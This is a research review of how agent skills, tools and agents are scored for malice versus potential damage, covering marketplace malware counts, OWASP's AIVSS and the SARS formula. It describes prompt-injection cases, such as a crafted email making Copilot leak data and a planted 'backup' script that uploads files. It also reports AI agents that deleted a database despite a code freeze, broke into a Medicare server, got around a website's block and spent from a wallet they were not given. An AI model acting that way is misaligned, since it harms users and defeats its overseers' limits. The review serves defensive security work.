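The 5.2 percent (1,619 skills) is the share that the scanner flagged for at least one severe pattern. The researchers decided in advance which of 14 patterns were severe enough to suggest malice or an immediate risk. These include hidden instructions and scrambled code, but also downloading a script and running it, which is how research-lookup installs its vendor's software. The scanner's 86.7 percent precision is for detecting vulnerabilities of any kind, not malice. When the researchers manually reviewed the 87 skills that looked most dangerous, they found clear signs of malicious intent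 in 23, or about a quarter, so "likely malicious" is too strong a description of all 1,619.

Liu, Chen and colleagues, who include several members of the earlier team, collected their skills from the same two marketplaces a month later. One marketplace had grown almost fivefold by then, but the stricter standard of evidence probably explains most of the difference. They first searched for suspicious patterns, which selected 4,287 skills, or 4.4 percent, close to the earlier 5.2 percent. They ran all 4,287 in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then independently examined the logs and code of each and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the rejected skills were benign tools with security-related functions, such as password managers and programs for testing defences.

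The 0.16 percent rate is a lower bound. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they ran the others for at most 60 seconds. They later checked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9 percent to be missed attacks. Applied to all the unconfirmed candidates, that would add about 78 malicious skills and raise the rate to 0.24 percent. Another 93.2 percent of the sample contained triggers that hadn't fired within the 60 seconds. If all such skills among the unconfirmed candidates were attacks, the rate would be about 4 percent, nearly closing the gap between the two studies. That seems unlikely, because harmless code also waits for particular conditions, but the published figures aren't enough to rule it out.

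The marketplaces' maintainers removed all 157 skills in response to a report from Liu, Chen and colleagues, so the removals are weaker evidence than the independent confirmation the researchers take them to be. One actor accounts for 85 of the 157 skills, and without those the rate would be 0.07 percent.

The standard of evidence for ClawHub's 206 verdicts falls between those of the other two counts. A model gave the verdicts based on the scanners' results, each skill's origin and the registry's moderation records, but nobody had to see the skill misbehave. For 50 of the 206, no scanner had flagged the skill. Some of the verdicts enforce ClawHub's policy and don't imply that the author deceived the user. The skill browse, for instance, openly helps users get around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. Koc and colleagues decline to use these verdicts to estimate how common malicious skills are. The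 same caution applies to the 5.4 percent that Pandey and colleagues report, because it also rests on a model's ratings.

Timing also affects the ClawHub figure, because a count of currently available skills misses those already removed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills from a historical copy of ClawHub that included removed skills. They manually confirmed that 76 (1.9 percent) were malicious, but did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. Only 8 of the 76 were still available when they published in February 2026.

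### What the surrounding project adds

The marketplaces' own scanners have produced far higher figures, flagging 46.8 percent of ClawHub's skills as suspicious in March 2026. Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many such flags come from examining a skill in isolation, so they checked whether flagged skills made sense within the GitHub projects that contained them. A command that looks suspicious by itself may be routine in a project for managing servers.

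They started with skills that two scanners had both flagged as serious. They excluded skills from ClawHub, which have no GitHub project attached, and drew a random sample of 3,000 from the rest. They could analyse 2,887 of these, using a language model to compare each skill with its project's README file and code. Fifteen, or 0.52 percent, still looked suspicious. This is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the table above.

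The result suggests that most of those alarms were false, but the check was fairly lenient. The model received at most three project files, with 100 lines from each, to control costs. Two reviewers also judged all 18 repositories they looked at benign, but that would happen about 15 percent of the time even if one in ten repositories were malicious. More importantly, a case counted as suspicious only if the repository itself looked suspicious, so a harmful skill inside a legitimate-looking project could pass. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a skill that might have passed this way, a copy of a legitimate presentation skill with three added lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script that secretly uploaded the user's files.

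## Whose intent counts when the author is not the attacker, or there is no attacker?

A skill's files are evidence about whoever wrote them, so a threat score works best when the author is also the attacker. But some authors openly build tools for attacking other people. An honest author's tool may follow instructions in text from a stranger, or a stranger may take over the project. An agent can also cause harm that nobody intended, as an OpenAI agent did in June 2026 when it broke into an Australian government website.

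### Tools for attacking other people

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces and had to decide how to count hacking tools. They call a skill malicious if it would harm the user who installs it, the user's environment or the agent's intended operation. They treat offensive and dual-use skills separately unless these also attack their own user or agent. (A dual-use tool has both legitimate and harmful uses, like the kits that security testers use to break into systems with the owner's permission.)

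Their scanner works in two steps. A small language model reads the whole skill, and the scanner keeps the passages to which that model pays most attention. A larger model then judges each passage together with a little of the surrounding text, and the scanner flags the skill if any passage scores above a threshold. In so short an extract, a sample attack from a security tool can look much like a real one, which leaves a good deal of sorting to people. Human reviewers looked at 359 flagged skills. They confirmed 131 as malicious and classed another 80 as offensive tooling. (The paper also reports a precision of 83 percent, which must rest on some other count, since 131 is only 36 percent of 359.)

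Of the 131 malicious skills, 82 posed as benign while carrying dangerous commands or code. The other 49 had no such disguise but still counted as malicious, because the definition depends on who is harmed, not on concealment. ClawHub's policy draws the line differently. ClawHub judged the skill browse malicious, even though any harm from getting past bot detection falls on the websites. Counting offensive tools as malicious would have raised Etteib and colleagues' figure by 61 percent.

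Antivirus makers have long dealt with software that is unwelcome but not malicious. Microsoft's Defender puts advertising software and installers that bring other programs with them in a category called potentially unwanted applications. Microsoft doesn't class these programs as malware, and a company's administrators can choose whether Defender blocks them or only logs them. The category depends on whether the person at the computer would want the program. Offensive skills differ because the people who don't want them are the targets, not the users. Still, leaving the decision to local policy also works well for these skills. A company could ban a password-cracking skill on office laptops and issue it to its security testers.

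If the threat score measures hostility towards the user, it should stay low for an openly offensive skill, while the risk score will usually be high. The low threat score could mislead a marketplace, though, which has good reason to remove a phishing kit even if the kit works exactly as its listing promises. A legitimate testing kit may have the same capabilities, and a scanner can't distinguish the two from their files because the difference lies in who uses them and whether the target has agreed. A separate "offensive" label, like the dual-use label in Malicious SkillBench, would alert the marketplace to apply its own rules without implying that the skill deceives its users.

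### Honest tools that read hostile text

Etteib and colleagues distinguish two forms of prompt injection by who is hostile. In the direct form, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its safety rules. In the indirect form, the user and the model's provider are both honest, and the hostile instructions are in something the model reads. Their example is a group of academics who hid instructions to write a positive review in their manuscripts, hoping that reviewers would use a language model to write the reviews. These academics needn't have known which software the reviewers used, let alone helped make it.

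*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes a more serious case among its 487 records of publicly disclosed events. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data even if the user never clicked on anything in the email. The registry lists this as a demonstrated weakness rather than realised harm because nobody documented any damage to a customer.

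Here the high threat score and the high risk score belong to different items. The email deserves a high threat score, but it has no access to anything and could do no damage on its own. Copilot deserves a low threat score but a high risk score, because it can reach the data. Raising Copilot's threat score because attackers can exploit it would turn the score into an estimate of exploitability and wrongly imply that Microsoft had malicious intent. It also wouldn't help to find the attacker, since the hostile email may not exist yet when the scanner examines the tool.

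Many defences against prompt injection depend on the malicious text being separate from the tool's own instructions, as it is in a poisoned email. Etteib and colleagues argue that these defences fail for skills, where a planted command sits among legitimate ones and has the same authority. An attacker who can edit a skill is therefore in a much stronger position than one who can only send email.

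### Honest projects under someone else's control

One way to get that position is to steal a release token, a credential for publishing new versions of software. Kumar and colleagues list a 2026 case in which someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a package.

Suppose version 12 of the honest backup tool does only what its listing says. A thief then uses the stolen token to publish version 13, which also copies the user's documents to the thief's server. The threat score should go from low to high, but the risk score would barely change because the tool already had full access to the account.

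A score that gave credit for the author's good record would change too slowly here. Etteib and colleagues built their scanner on the assumption that it sees only the skill, so the author's reputation can't help version 13 pass. The verdict also has to name the version it applies to, rather than condemn the whole project. With ordinary malware no version is safe, but after a takeover version 12 may still be fine, and the real author may soon publish a clean version 14.

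Dependencies are harder because a hostile change may be in a package that the tool downloads when it runs. The tool's own files then stay the same, and scanning them again would give the same scores as before. The package should get the high threat score, and every skill that uses it should carry a warning. To support this, the scanner has to record which package versions it examined and when.

The honest author may still bear some blame, since leaving a release token exposed is careless, and users might want to know about it. But neither score measures carelessness, and raising the threat score for it would make that score measure something other than intent.

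### Harm with no attacker

In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues' registry has 92 records of such incidents with no adversary, some involving physical machines, and somebody suffered real harm in 87 of them. Among the records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 involved real harm, and 34 of those had no adversary. The figures don't show how often agents fail, because the registry covers only public events, and a failure without an attacker probably becomes public mostly when it does damage. The researchers also work for a company that sells security products for agents. But 34 of 81 is too large a share to leave out of a scanner's checks, and a search for malicious intent would have found nothing in any of the 34.

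Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to produce failures of this kind in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*. In one example, a user asks an agent to edit the settings for SSH, the remote login system, to create an account with limited access. Without being asked, the agent turns on password logins for every account on the machine, which weakens the whole system.

Their method, AutoElicit, starts from ordinary computer tasks. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during a task and changes the instruction slightly to make it more likely, for example by leaving out a constraint. The system then runs the agent, examines what it did and revises the wording, while checking that the request stays realistic and harmless. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, the system found wordings that led to harm for up to 72.5 percent of the starting instructions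 for operating-system tasks and 60.8 percent of those that involved several applications. An ordinary user would see far fewer failures, because the system searches for wordings that cause them. The successful wordings also caused harm with other companies' agents, which suggests the problem isn't limited to one model.

Jones and colleagues don't count harmful results caused by plain slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save. They count a result only if the agent worked towards it on purpose, usually because it misread the request. They look for evidence of this in the agent's written reasoning, which they call an imperfect proxy. So even without an attacker, the agent has something resembling intent. But whether the agent deleted a file on purpose or by a slip hardly matters for a risk score, because the user loses the file either way.

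The Medicare breach was also more than a slip. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the public models' usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and wrote and read back a small test file.

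OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't email the agency responsible until 10 September. The email said a review had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, and no deleted data. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised to work with Australia on AI cyber behaviour, "whether malicious or unintentional". Neither word fits the agent very well, because nobody wished the agency harm but the agent didn't enter the server by accident.

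OpenAI has published other cases in which the agent's written reasoning is more revealing. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website. The site blocked the first request, but the model got around the block. Its reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical, and it carried on each time. Another model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and spent money from it, reasoning that it could use the wallet because the details were public. When its reasoning later returned to whether this had been ethical, it described the funds as "effectively abandoned".

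In a person, that would be good evidence of knowing wrongdoing. One could therefore argue that an agent should have its own threat score, and OWASP does have a category called "Rogue Agents". But the models seem to have been trying to finish their tasks, with no sign that they wanted anyone to suffer. Training may also have encouraged them. An automated grader marked some of the answers in the hospital case correct, and Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's argument, about a related incident, that when a scoring program misses a cheat and rewards it, such cheats become more likely. A model may also behave like this in one task and not in another, so a single score for its character would be hard to interpret.

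It seems better to record such behaviour as a property of the agent, under its own name, and to use the threat score to show that nobody has found a hostile party. The score shouldn't be a plain zero, because readers would think the agent is safe. The risk score should be high for any agent with live internet access and few safeguards, even if its last incident was mild. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made much the same distinction in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), calling the direct implications of the breach "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable", since a similar one elsewhere could be more serious.

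### Author, artefact or scenario

A scanner's designers can attach the threat score to the author, to the artefact (one version of a skill, package or document) or to a scenario that specifies who does what to whom. This choice changes the threat score considerably. It matters less for the risk score, because damage depends on access rather than on who is to blame.

| Case | Threat score for the author | Threat score for the artefact | Threat score for the scenario |
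|---|---|---|---|
| Openly offensive tool | Low towards the user, unknown towards others | Low, with an "offensive" label | Depends on who uses it and whether the target agreed |
| Honest tool that reads planted text | Low | Low for the tool, high for the text | High for whoever planted the text |
| Honest project after a takeover | Low, which is misleading | High from the first hostile version | High for whoever took it over |
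| Agent that does harm with no attacker | No hostile author | No hostile content | No hostile party, but the harm is on record |

Scoring authors is the best defence against repeat offenders. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues identified, 85 came from a single actor, and banning that actor would have dealt with all 85. But ClawHub accepted week-old GitHub accounts, so a banned author could return under another name fairly easily, and an attacker can also take over an honest author's account.

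Naming a skill's author is also the choice most likely to hurt innocent people. Reviewers confirmed the suspicion for only 157 of the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously in Liu, Chen and colleagues' tests, so a marketplace that had named authors before that review would have made nearly four unsupported accusations for every supported one. A careless developer can quickly fix an undocumented network request but can't easily prove what they meant by it, and a future employer who searches for their name may still find the accusation. Users have a right to know about an author who keeps uploading hostile skills, which is a reason to name people after somebody has confirmed a pattern, rather than because of a scanner's score.

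A scanner can examine an artefact, and other people can check the result. The warning "This version sends the user's SSH keys to an undocumented address" is useful, and it remains true whether the author, a thief or a researcher put the code there. Even good intentions may not protect users. One research demonstration in Kumar and colleagues' registry ran outside code on the machines of 16 users who hadn't consented. The weakness of scoring artefacts is that a tool or agent built without malice looks clean, however much harm it could do in the wrong circumstances.

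Scenarios handle all four cases. Kumar and colleagues record separately who or what acted, how the event became public, and whether anyone suffered harm, so a proof of concept isn't confused with a real loss. But they flagged 113 of their 487 records as debatable on who or what acted. OpenAI also reports case by case, under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Both describe events that have already happened. A scanner has to rate a skill in advance, so using scenarios would mean guessing which of the many possible ones matter.

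For a marketplace, the best default seems to be scoring each version of the artefact and recording the suspected party in a separate field that may stay empty. A company that runs agents has fewer items to assess and knows much more about what its agents can reach, so it can write out scenarios as well.

None of these schemes scores carelessness yet, and the law may address it before they do. After the Medicare breach, a review for the Australian government suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose AI models engage in harmful conduct. According to Information Age, the offence would depend on whether the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone intended it.

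## How is potential damage scored?

A reviewer can estimate potential damage without knowing who would cause it, so the lack of an attacker is less of a problem here than for a threat score. Choosing where to start the estimate is harder. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system, starts from a flaw and raises its severity to account for the surrounding agent. Other methods start from what a skill can access or from the usual consequences of a coding mistake.

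Of these methods, AIVSS has the most detailed specification. Version 0.8 came out on March 19, 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). It still seems to be the latest version as of early December, although OWASP had planned to follow version 0.5 with version 1.0.

### The severity of the flaw

The first input is a vulnerability's CVSS 4.0 base score, from 0 to 10. An assessor rates the vulnerability on eleven metrics. Five concern how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, whether it depends on special conditions, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something. Three concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability on the attacked system. The last three concern the same losses on other systems, which matter a lot for agents because a compromised agent can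 often reach other systems through its tools.

*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes how the calculator turns these ratings into a base score. The calculator places each combination of ratings in a group of similar severity and looks up the group's score in a table of 270 entries, rather than simply adding the ratings. The table gives the score for the worst combination in the group, so the calculator lowers it for milder ones.

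One of OWASP's worked examples involves an online assistant with a long memory. An attacker uses carefully worded prompts to gradually shift the assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers without alerting the monitoring system. The attacker needs no account, but the attack is complex and requires an active dialogue. The losses of confidentiality and integrity are low, and no other systems are affected. The base score is a low 2.1.

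That 2.1 partly reflects the difficulty of the attack, so even the base score doesn't measure damage alone. An assessor could also reasonably rate the attack as less complex and start from a higher score because, as OWASP pointed out in version 0.5, some agents simply obey instructions they read on a web page.

### What the agent adds

The second input is a set of ten factors that describe the agent. The assessor rates each one 0, 0.5 or 1.

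| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud systems |
| Natural language | Takes only structured inputs | Uses it to find and answer things, not to act | Prompts directly drive planning and tool use |
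| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as the user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation, with strict guardrails | High variation, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full, traceable logs | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory across sessions |
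| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, for example per tool | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' systems |
| Multi-agent interaction | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among many agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

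The ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10, which goes into two formulas:

AARS = (10 − base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base + AARS) × mitigation factor

The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the amount the agent adds to the flaw's own severity. The first bracket is the distance between the base score and 10, and the factors and the threat multiplier determine how much of that distance the agent adds. The mitigation factor then reduces the total if the organisation has effective controls.

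| Multiplier | Situation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers are already exploiting the flaw | 1.00 |
| Threat | Working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists (default) | 0.97 |
| Threat | No known exploit | 0.50 |
| Mitigation | Controls are missing or ineffective (default) | 1.00 |
| Mitigation | Controls are partial or untested | 0.83 |
| Mitigation | Controls are strong, tested and consistently enforced | 0.67 |

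OWASP rounds the result to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS. It warns that the scores only rank vulnerabilities and should not be averaged.

OWASP justifies the added amount with the example of a database flaw that has a base score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor without asking anyone. With the default multipliers, a factor sum of 5 is enough to raise this flaw from high to critical, since 8 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 8.97, which rounds to 9.0.

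### How a 2.1 becomes a 7.1

For the assistant that gives inaccurate answers, OWASP gives a full point each to natural language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification. Autonomy gets half a point because the attacker has to keep the conversation going. Tools, identity and multi-agent interaction get zero. The factors sum to 6.5, and the agent adds 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. The total is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and raises the flaw from low to high severity.

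The table below shows what happens to this case when one or two inputs change. Only the first row is OWASP's.

| Change | Calculation | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 | 7.1 | High |
| Attackers are exploiting the flaw | 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 1.00 | 7.2 | High |
| No known exploit | 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.50 | 4.7 | Medium |
| Strong mitigation | (2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97) × 0.67 | 4.7 | Medium |
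| No known exploit and strong mitigation | (2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.50) × 0.67 | 3.1 | Low |
| Self-modification rated 0.5 instead of 1 | 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.60 × 0.97 | 6.7 | Medium |

The change in the last row is quite plausible. OWASP gives self-modification a full point because the assistant updates its own goal during the attack. But the rubric gives a full point only to agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. An agent that can only update its own prompts or settings gets half a point, and updating a goal seems closer to that. Because the base score is so low, half a point is enough to move the result into another band.

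The zeros for tools, identity and multi-agent interaction are also surprising in a measure of damage, because these factors best indicate how far harm could spread. The assistant can mislead its user but can't do much else. Its score rises mainly because it is unpredictable, hard to monitor and able to remember the attacker's suggestions. Those are good reasons for concern, since a user might rely on wrong answers for months before noticing, but they mostly affect how easily the attack could succeed and how long it could last. Because the ten factors have equal weight, poor logging adds as much to the score as control of a company's cloud systems.

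OWASP interprets the 7.1 score to mean that the agent, not the flaw, is the main source of risk, so fixing the flaw alone would do little good. That conclusion is useful, but it comes from comparing 7.1 with 2.1. A reader who sees only the 7.1 can't tell this case from a more serious flaw in a simpler agent.

### Attacker activity in a damage score

The threat multiplier reflects what outsiders have done so far to exploit a flaw, not the damage the flaw could cause or the author's intent. The assistant's score falls from 7.1 to 4.7 when nobody knows of an exploit, even though the flaw, the agent and the possible harm to the user are the same. If somebody then publishes an exploit, the score returns to 7.1 without any change to the software.

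This information is useful to a security team deciding what to fix first, but including it makes the combined number partly a measure of urgency. Pairing that number with a threat score would no longer keep damage separate from attackers' behaviour.

OWASP sets the default close to the maximum because attacks on agents are often written in ordinary language and need little technical preparation, and because attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. This reasoning is sensible but fits poorly with the value of 0.50 for flaws with no known exploit. If attackers can produce an exploit so quickly, its absence today isn't a strong reason to halve the agent's contribution. In version 0.5, OWASP suggested 0.91 for the same situation.

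The multiplier has the most effect on minor flaws, where the agent adds most to the score. In another of OWASP's cases, where an attacker gets an agent to infect internal systems, the base score is 9.4 and the final score is 9.9. With no known exploit, the final score would still be 9.7. Choosing between the two higher values of the multiplier changes a score by at most 0.3, so in practice the assessor mainly needs to determine whether an exploit is known.

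The mitigation factor is easier to justify in a damage score because some controls limit the damage, such as one that stops an agent from deleting shared files. But the factor also covers controls such as a filter for hostile prompts, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't reduce the harm if it does. An assessor could also count one control twice. For example, a rule that a person must approve every action lowers the autonomy rating and may also count as mitigation.

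Strong mitigation multiplies a flaw's score by 0.67, so no flaw can score above 6.7, which is medium, once the assessor accepts that the controls are strong. OWASP's supply-chain case, in which a compromised library takes over the host computer, would drop from 9.7 to 6.5, below the unprotected assistant that gives inaccurate answers. That might be right if the controls work, but it depends heavily on the assessor's judgement of them. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work.

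### Powerful tools without a flaw

AIVSS scores only vulnerabilities, and the honest backup tool described earlier may not have one. An assessor could reasonably treat its broad credential as a flaw if the tool could do its job with less access. But the tool has to delete old copies, so it needs at least some of its destructive power, and there is no obvious base score for power the tool needs.

Entering 0 as the base score doesn't help. The formula then reduces to the factor sum times the two multipliers, so with the default values any agent with a factor sum of 6 gets 5.8. Most of the factors also describe the agent running the skill, not the skill. A harmless skill that changes the font in a document would get about the same score as the backup tool if both ran in the same agent.

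Malicious skills fit CVSS poorly for similar reasons, although assessors can sometimes get around this. OWASP scores the compromised library by treating the agent's exposure to it as the vulnerability, which gives a base score of 9.3. But when Hossain and colleagues applied CVSS to 78 skills they had confirmed as malicious, the average scores for the seven categories of skills ranged from only 1.84 to 4.54. They say the scores are low partly because CVSS can't capture what a skill's instructions can do in combination with other skills.

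### The formula in version 0.5

Pandey and colleagues use the agent factors from version 0.5, which combined them with the base score in a much simpler way:

AIVSS = ((base + AARS) / 2) × threat multiplier

In this version AARS was the sum of the ten factors, so the abbreviation refers to different quantities in the two versions. OWASP described it as a standalone score for the risk in the agent's architecture. It is easier to adapt to a skill with no flaw because it can be calculated without a base score. In its examples, though, OWASP rated the factors separately for each type of attack, so the sum wasn't a fixed property of an agent. The list of factors was almost the same, but version 0.8 drops goal-driven planning, adds the natural-language interface and replaces memory use with persistence.

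The final score of the assistant with the shifted goal rose from 3.0 in version 0.5 to 7.1 in version 0.8. About half of that increase comes from the new formula, which would give 5.2 with the old factor sum of 4.0. The rest comes from the higher factor sum, mostly because OWASP now gives full points for opacity, memory and self-modification, all of which it had rated 0 for essentially the same scenario.

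The old formula's one serious weakness was that a simple agent could make a severe flaw look moderate. The compromised library gave an attacker complete control of the host, but its base score of 9.3 and factor sum of 1.0 produced a final score of only 5.0. OWASP defended this result at the time, arguing that the agent's abilities did little to make the initial attack worse. In version 0.8, the agent can only add to the base score, and the library gets 9.7.

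The new formula has the opposite weakness of pushing most scores towards the top. Seven of the ten cases in version 0.8 are critical and the other three are high. On their base scores alone, three would be critical, three high, three medium and one low. A team deciding which findings to deal with first may therefore learn less from the final scores than from the base scores, except where a minor flaw's score has risen sharply.

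### Damage scores labelled as malice

Hossain and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't need a flaw. Their Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), published in June 2026, is part of a testing system called SkillVetBench. A language model reads a skill's instructions, code and settings and rates five dimensions from 0 to 3. The score is a weighted sum:

SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) / 2.7

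Dividing by 2.7 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10. The table defines the abbreviations and gives hypothetical ratings for the two invented skills from earlier. The backup tool is now a version for a team's shared account.

| Dimension | Weight | Rating of 0 | Rating of 3 | Backup tool | Note-tidying skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk (IFR) | 2 | No free text affects what the skill does | Text from users goes straight into its instructions | 1 | 1 |
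| Data gravity (DG) | 1.5 | Public data only | Health records, private keys or login secrets | 3 | 1 |
| Action irreversibility (AI) | 1.5 | Only reads | Permanent actions, such as deletions or sent messages | 3 | 3 |
| Blast radius (BR) | 2 | Affects only the user's own resources | Affects outside systems or other organisations | 1 | 0 |
| Chain amplification (CA) | 2 | No more dangerous alongside other skills | Lets other skills steal data, spread or persist | 3 | 1 |
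| **SARS** | | | | **7.0** | **3.7** |

A score below 4 counts as benign, 4.0 to 6.9 as suspicious, and 7.0 or more as malicious. The honest backup tool is therefore labeled malicious, while the skill that secretly sends the user's preferences to its author is labeled benign. Someone else might choose slightly different ratings. For example, if the backup tool served only one user's private account, it would score 6.3 and be labeled suspicious. But no choice of ratings would make the score reflect the author's intentions, because none of the five dimensions covers them.

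Data gravity, action irreversibility and blast radius measure potential damage, and together they have 5 of the 9 units of weight. Chain amplification, which measures the additional damage a skill could do in combination with other skills, brings the total to 7. Instruction fidelity risk has the remaining 2 and measures how easily someone could hijack the skill. It is closer to vulnerability than to malice, since an honest but careless author could easily write a skill that obeys hostile text.

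To guard against false accusations, SkillVetBench gives a skill a final verdict of malicious only if it does something harmful in an isolated test environment and the logs record it, whatever its score. SkillVetBench flagged all 78 malicious skills in the test set, but only 6 received the final verdict of malicious, and the other 72 remained labelled suspicious. The system also looks for seven categories of vulnerability, including suspicious transfers of data, so it might still detect the note-tidying skill despite its low score.

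However, harmful behaviour in a test isn't always evidence of the author's intent. Hossain and colleagues gave the skills both ordinary requests and hostile prompts designed to trigger misuse. In one test, they asked a skill called update, which was supposed to keep other skills up to date, only for a version check, but the agent then tried to install an unrelated trading program. That is reasonable grounds to suspect the skill, although the agent could have made a mistake. In another test, a hostile prompt led an agent to overwrite the instructions of a social-media skill and schedule ten repeating tasks. This shows that an attacker could misuse the skill, but it is little evidence of what the skill's author intended.

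For the researchers' test set, the published averages imply a mean SARS of about 1.7 for the 22 benign skills and between 5.1 and 6.6 for the seven malicious categories. But the benign skills had to show no sign of any of the seven vulnerabilities, and those signs include running system commands, installing packages and sending data to outside addresses. Legitimate skills with wide access would have had trouble qualifying. The test therefore shows that the score can separate malicious skills from fairly harmless ones, which is much easier than separating them from powerful legitimate ones.

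### Scores based on known types of weakness

AIVSS and SARS both depend on someone's judgement of each case. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara et al., 2026) avoids much of this judgement by using two public catalogues from MITRE, the non-profit that also runs ATLAS. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of software mistakes, such as a missing permission check, and CAPEC lists the attack patterns that exploit them.

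The researchers used automated tools to examine the code of 222 popular open-source MCP servers written in Python. They found at least one weakness with a match in the catalogues in 191 of them, or 86 percent. Each type of weakness has a risk score based on the familiar idea of likelihood times impact:

Likelihood = likelihood of attack × likelihood of exploit × number of ways the weakness can enter the software

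Impact = typical severity × number of types of consequence

For a weakness that lets users bypass access checks by changing an identifier, the five values are 3, 3, 1, 5 and 3, which multiply to 135. In the published scores, the worst type of weakness is incorrect permissions on a critical resource, at 100. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, is next at 83.3. A missing permission check, the most common weakness in the sample, scores 33.3.

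These scores are easy to reproduce but only loosely related to damage. Counting the types of consequence doesn't measure how bad any of them is, so four minor consequences can score higher than one disaster. CWE also has no likelihood rating for 76.4 percent of its entries, and the researchers fill such gaps with the rating of a related attack pattern from CAPEC. In those cases the formula multiplies the same rating by itself.

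To score a whole server, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues take an average weighted toward the worst weaknesses, then multiply it by log₁₀(N + 1), where N is the number of findings. The logarithm makes long lists of findings count for less than they do when a scanner simply adds up points. Even so, a server with nine missing permission checks would score 33.3, ahead of a server with one SQL injection flaw at about 25. The researchers then rescale the results so that the lowest server in the sample gets 0 and the highest gets 100. A server's risk band therefore depends partly on which other servers they examined.

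Like AIVSS, this method has nothing to score if the code has no known weakness. A carefully written server that can delete a company's entire database would look safer than a sloppy one that only provides weather forecasts. The method also gives a very low score, 5.0, to the weakness that covers confused deputies, although it is the one most closely related to prompt injection. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues acknowledge that the real impact of such a weakness depends heavily on which tools and resources the server can reach, but their formula includes neither.

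## What happens when the same skills are scored on both?

In Pandey and colleagues' sample, almost every skill with a threat verdict could also do serious damage, but most skills that could do serious damage had no threat verdict. A much larger comparison of ClawHub's scanners also found that most risky skills aren't malicious. But it seems to show that malicious skills rarely get risk warnings, which would contradict Pandey and colleagues. The discrepancy probably comes from what the scanners read or failed to read.

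### Choosing and scoring the listings

Pandey and colleagues scanned 3,947 listings from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub between 28 July and 25 August 2026. They sampled from bands of popularity, measured by stars on skillsmp and downloads on ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which others already examine closely, and unused skills, which endanger nobody. The percentages therefore describe this sample, not the marketplaces as a whole. The typical publisher has one listing in the sample, but one publisher has 266, so that publisher's habits could noticeably shift the totals.

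Earlier researchers who ran skills in isolated environments, such as Liu, Chen and colleagues, mostly chose ones that already looked suspicious. That is a sensible way to find malware, but it tends to leave out non-malicious skills with wide access. Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of their listings, whatever the scanner had found in the files.

To produce the scores, a language model reads every file in a skill, including the scripts, and compares it with a set of security criteria. It labels each finding as a threat or a risk. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5 for 5,791 listings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the other 518. Four fixed checks look for things a program can find reliably, such as passwords written into the code and invisible characters.

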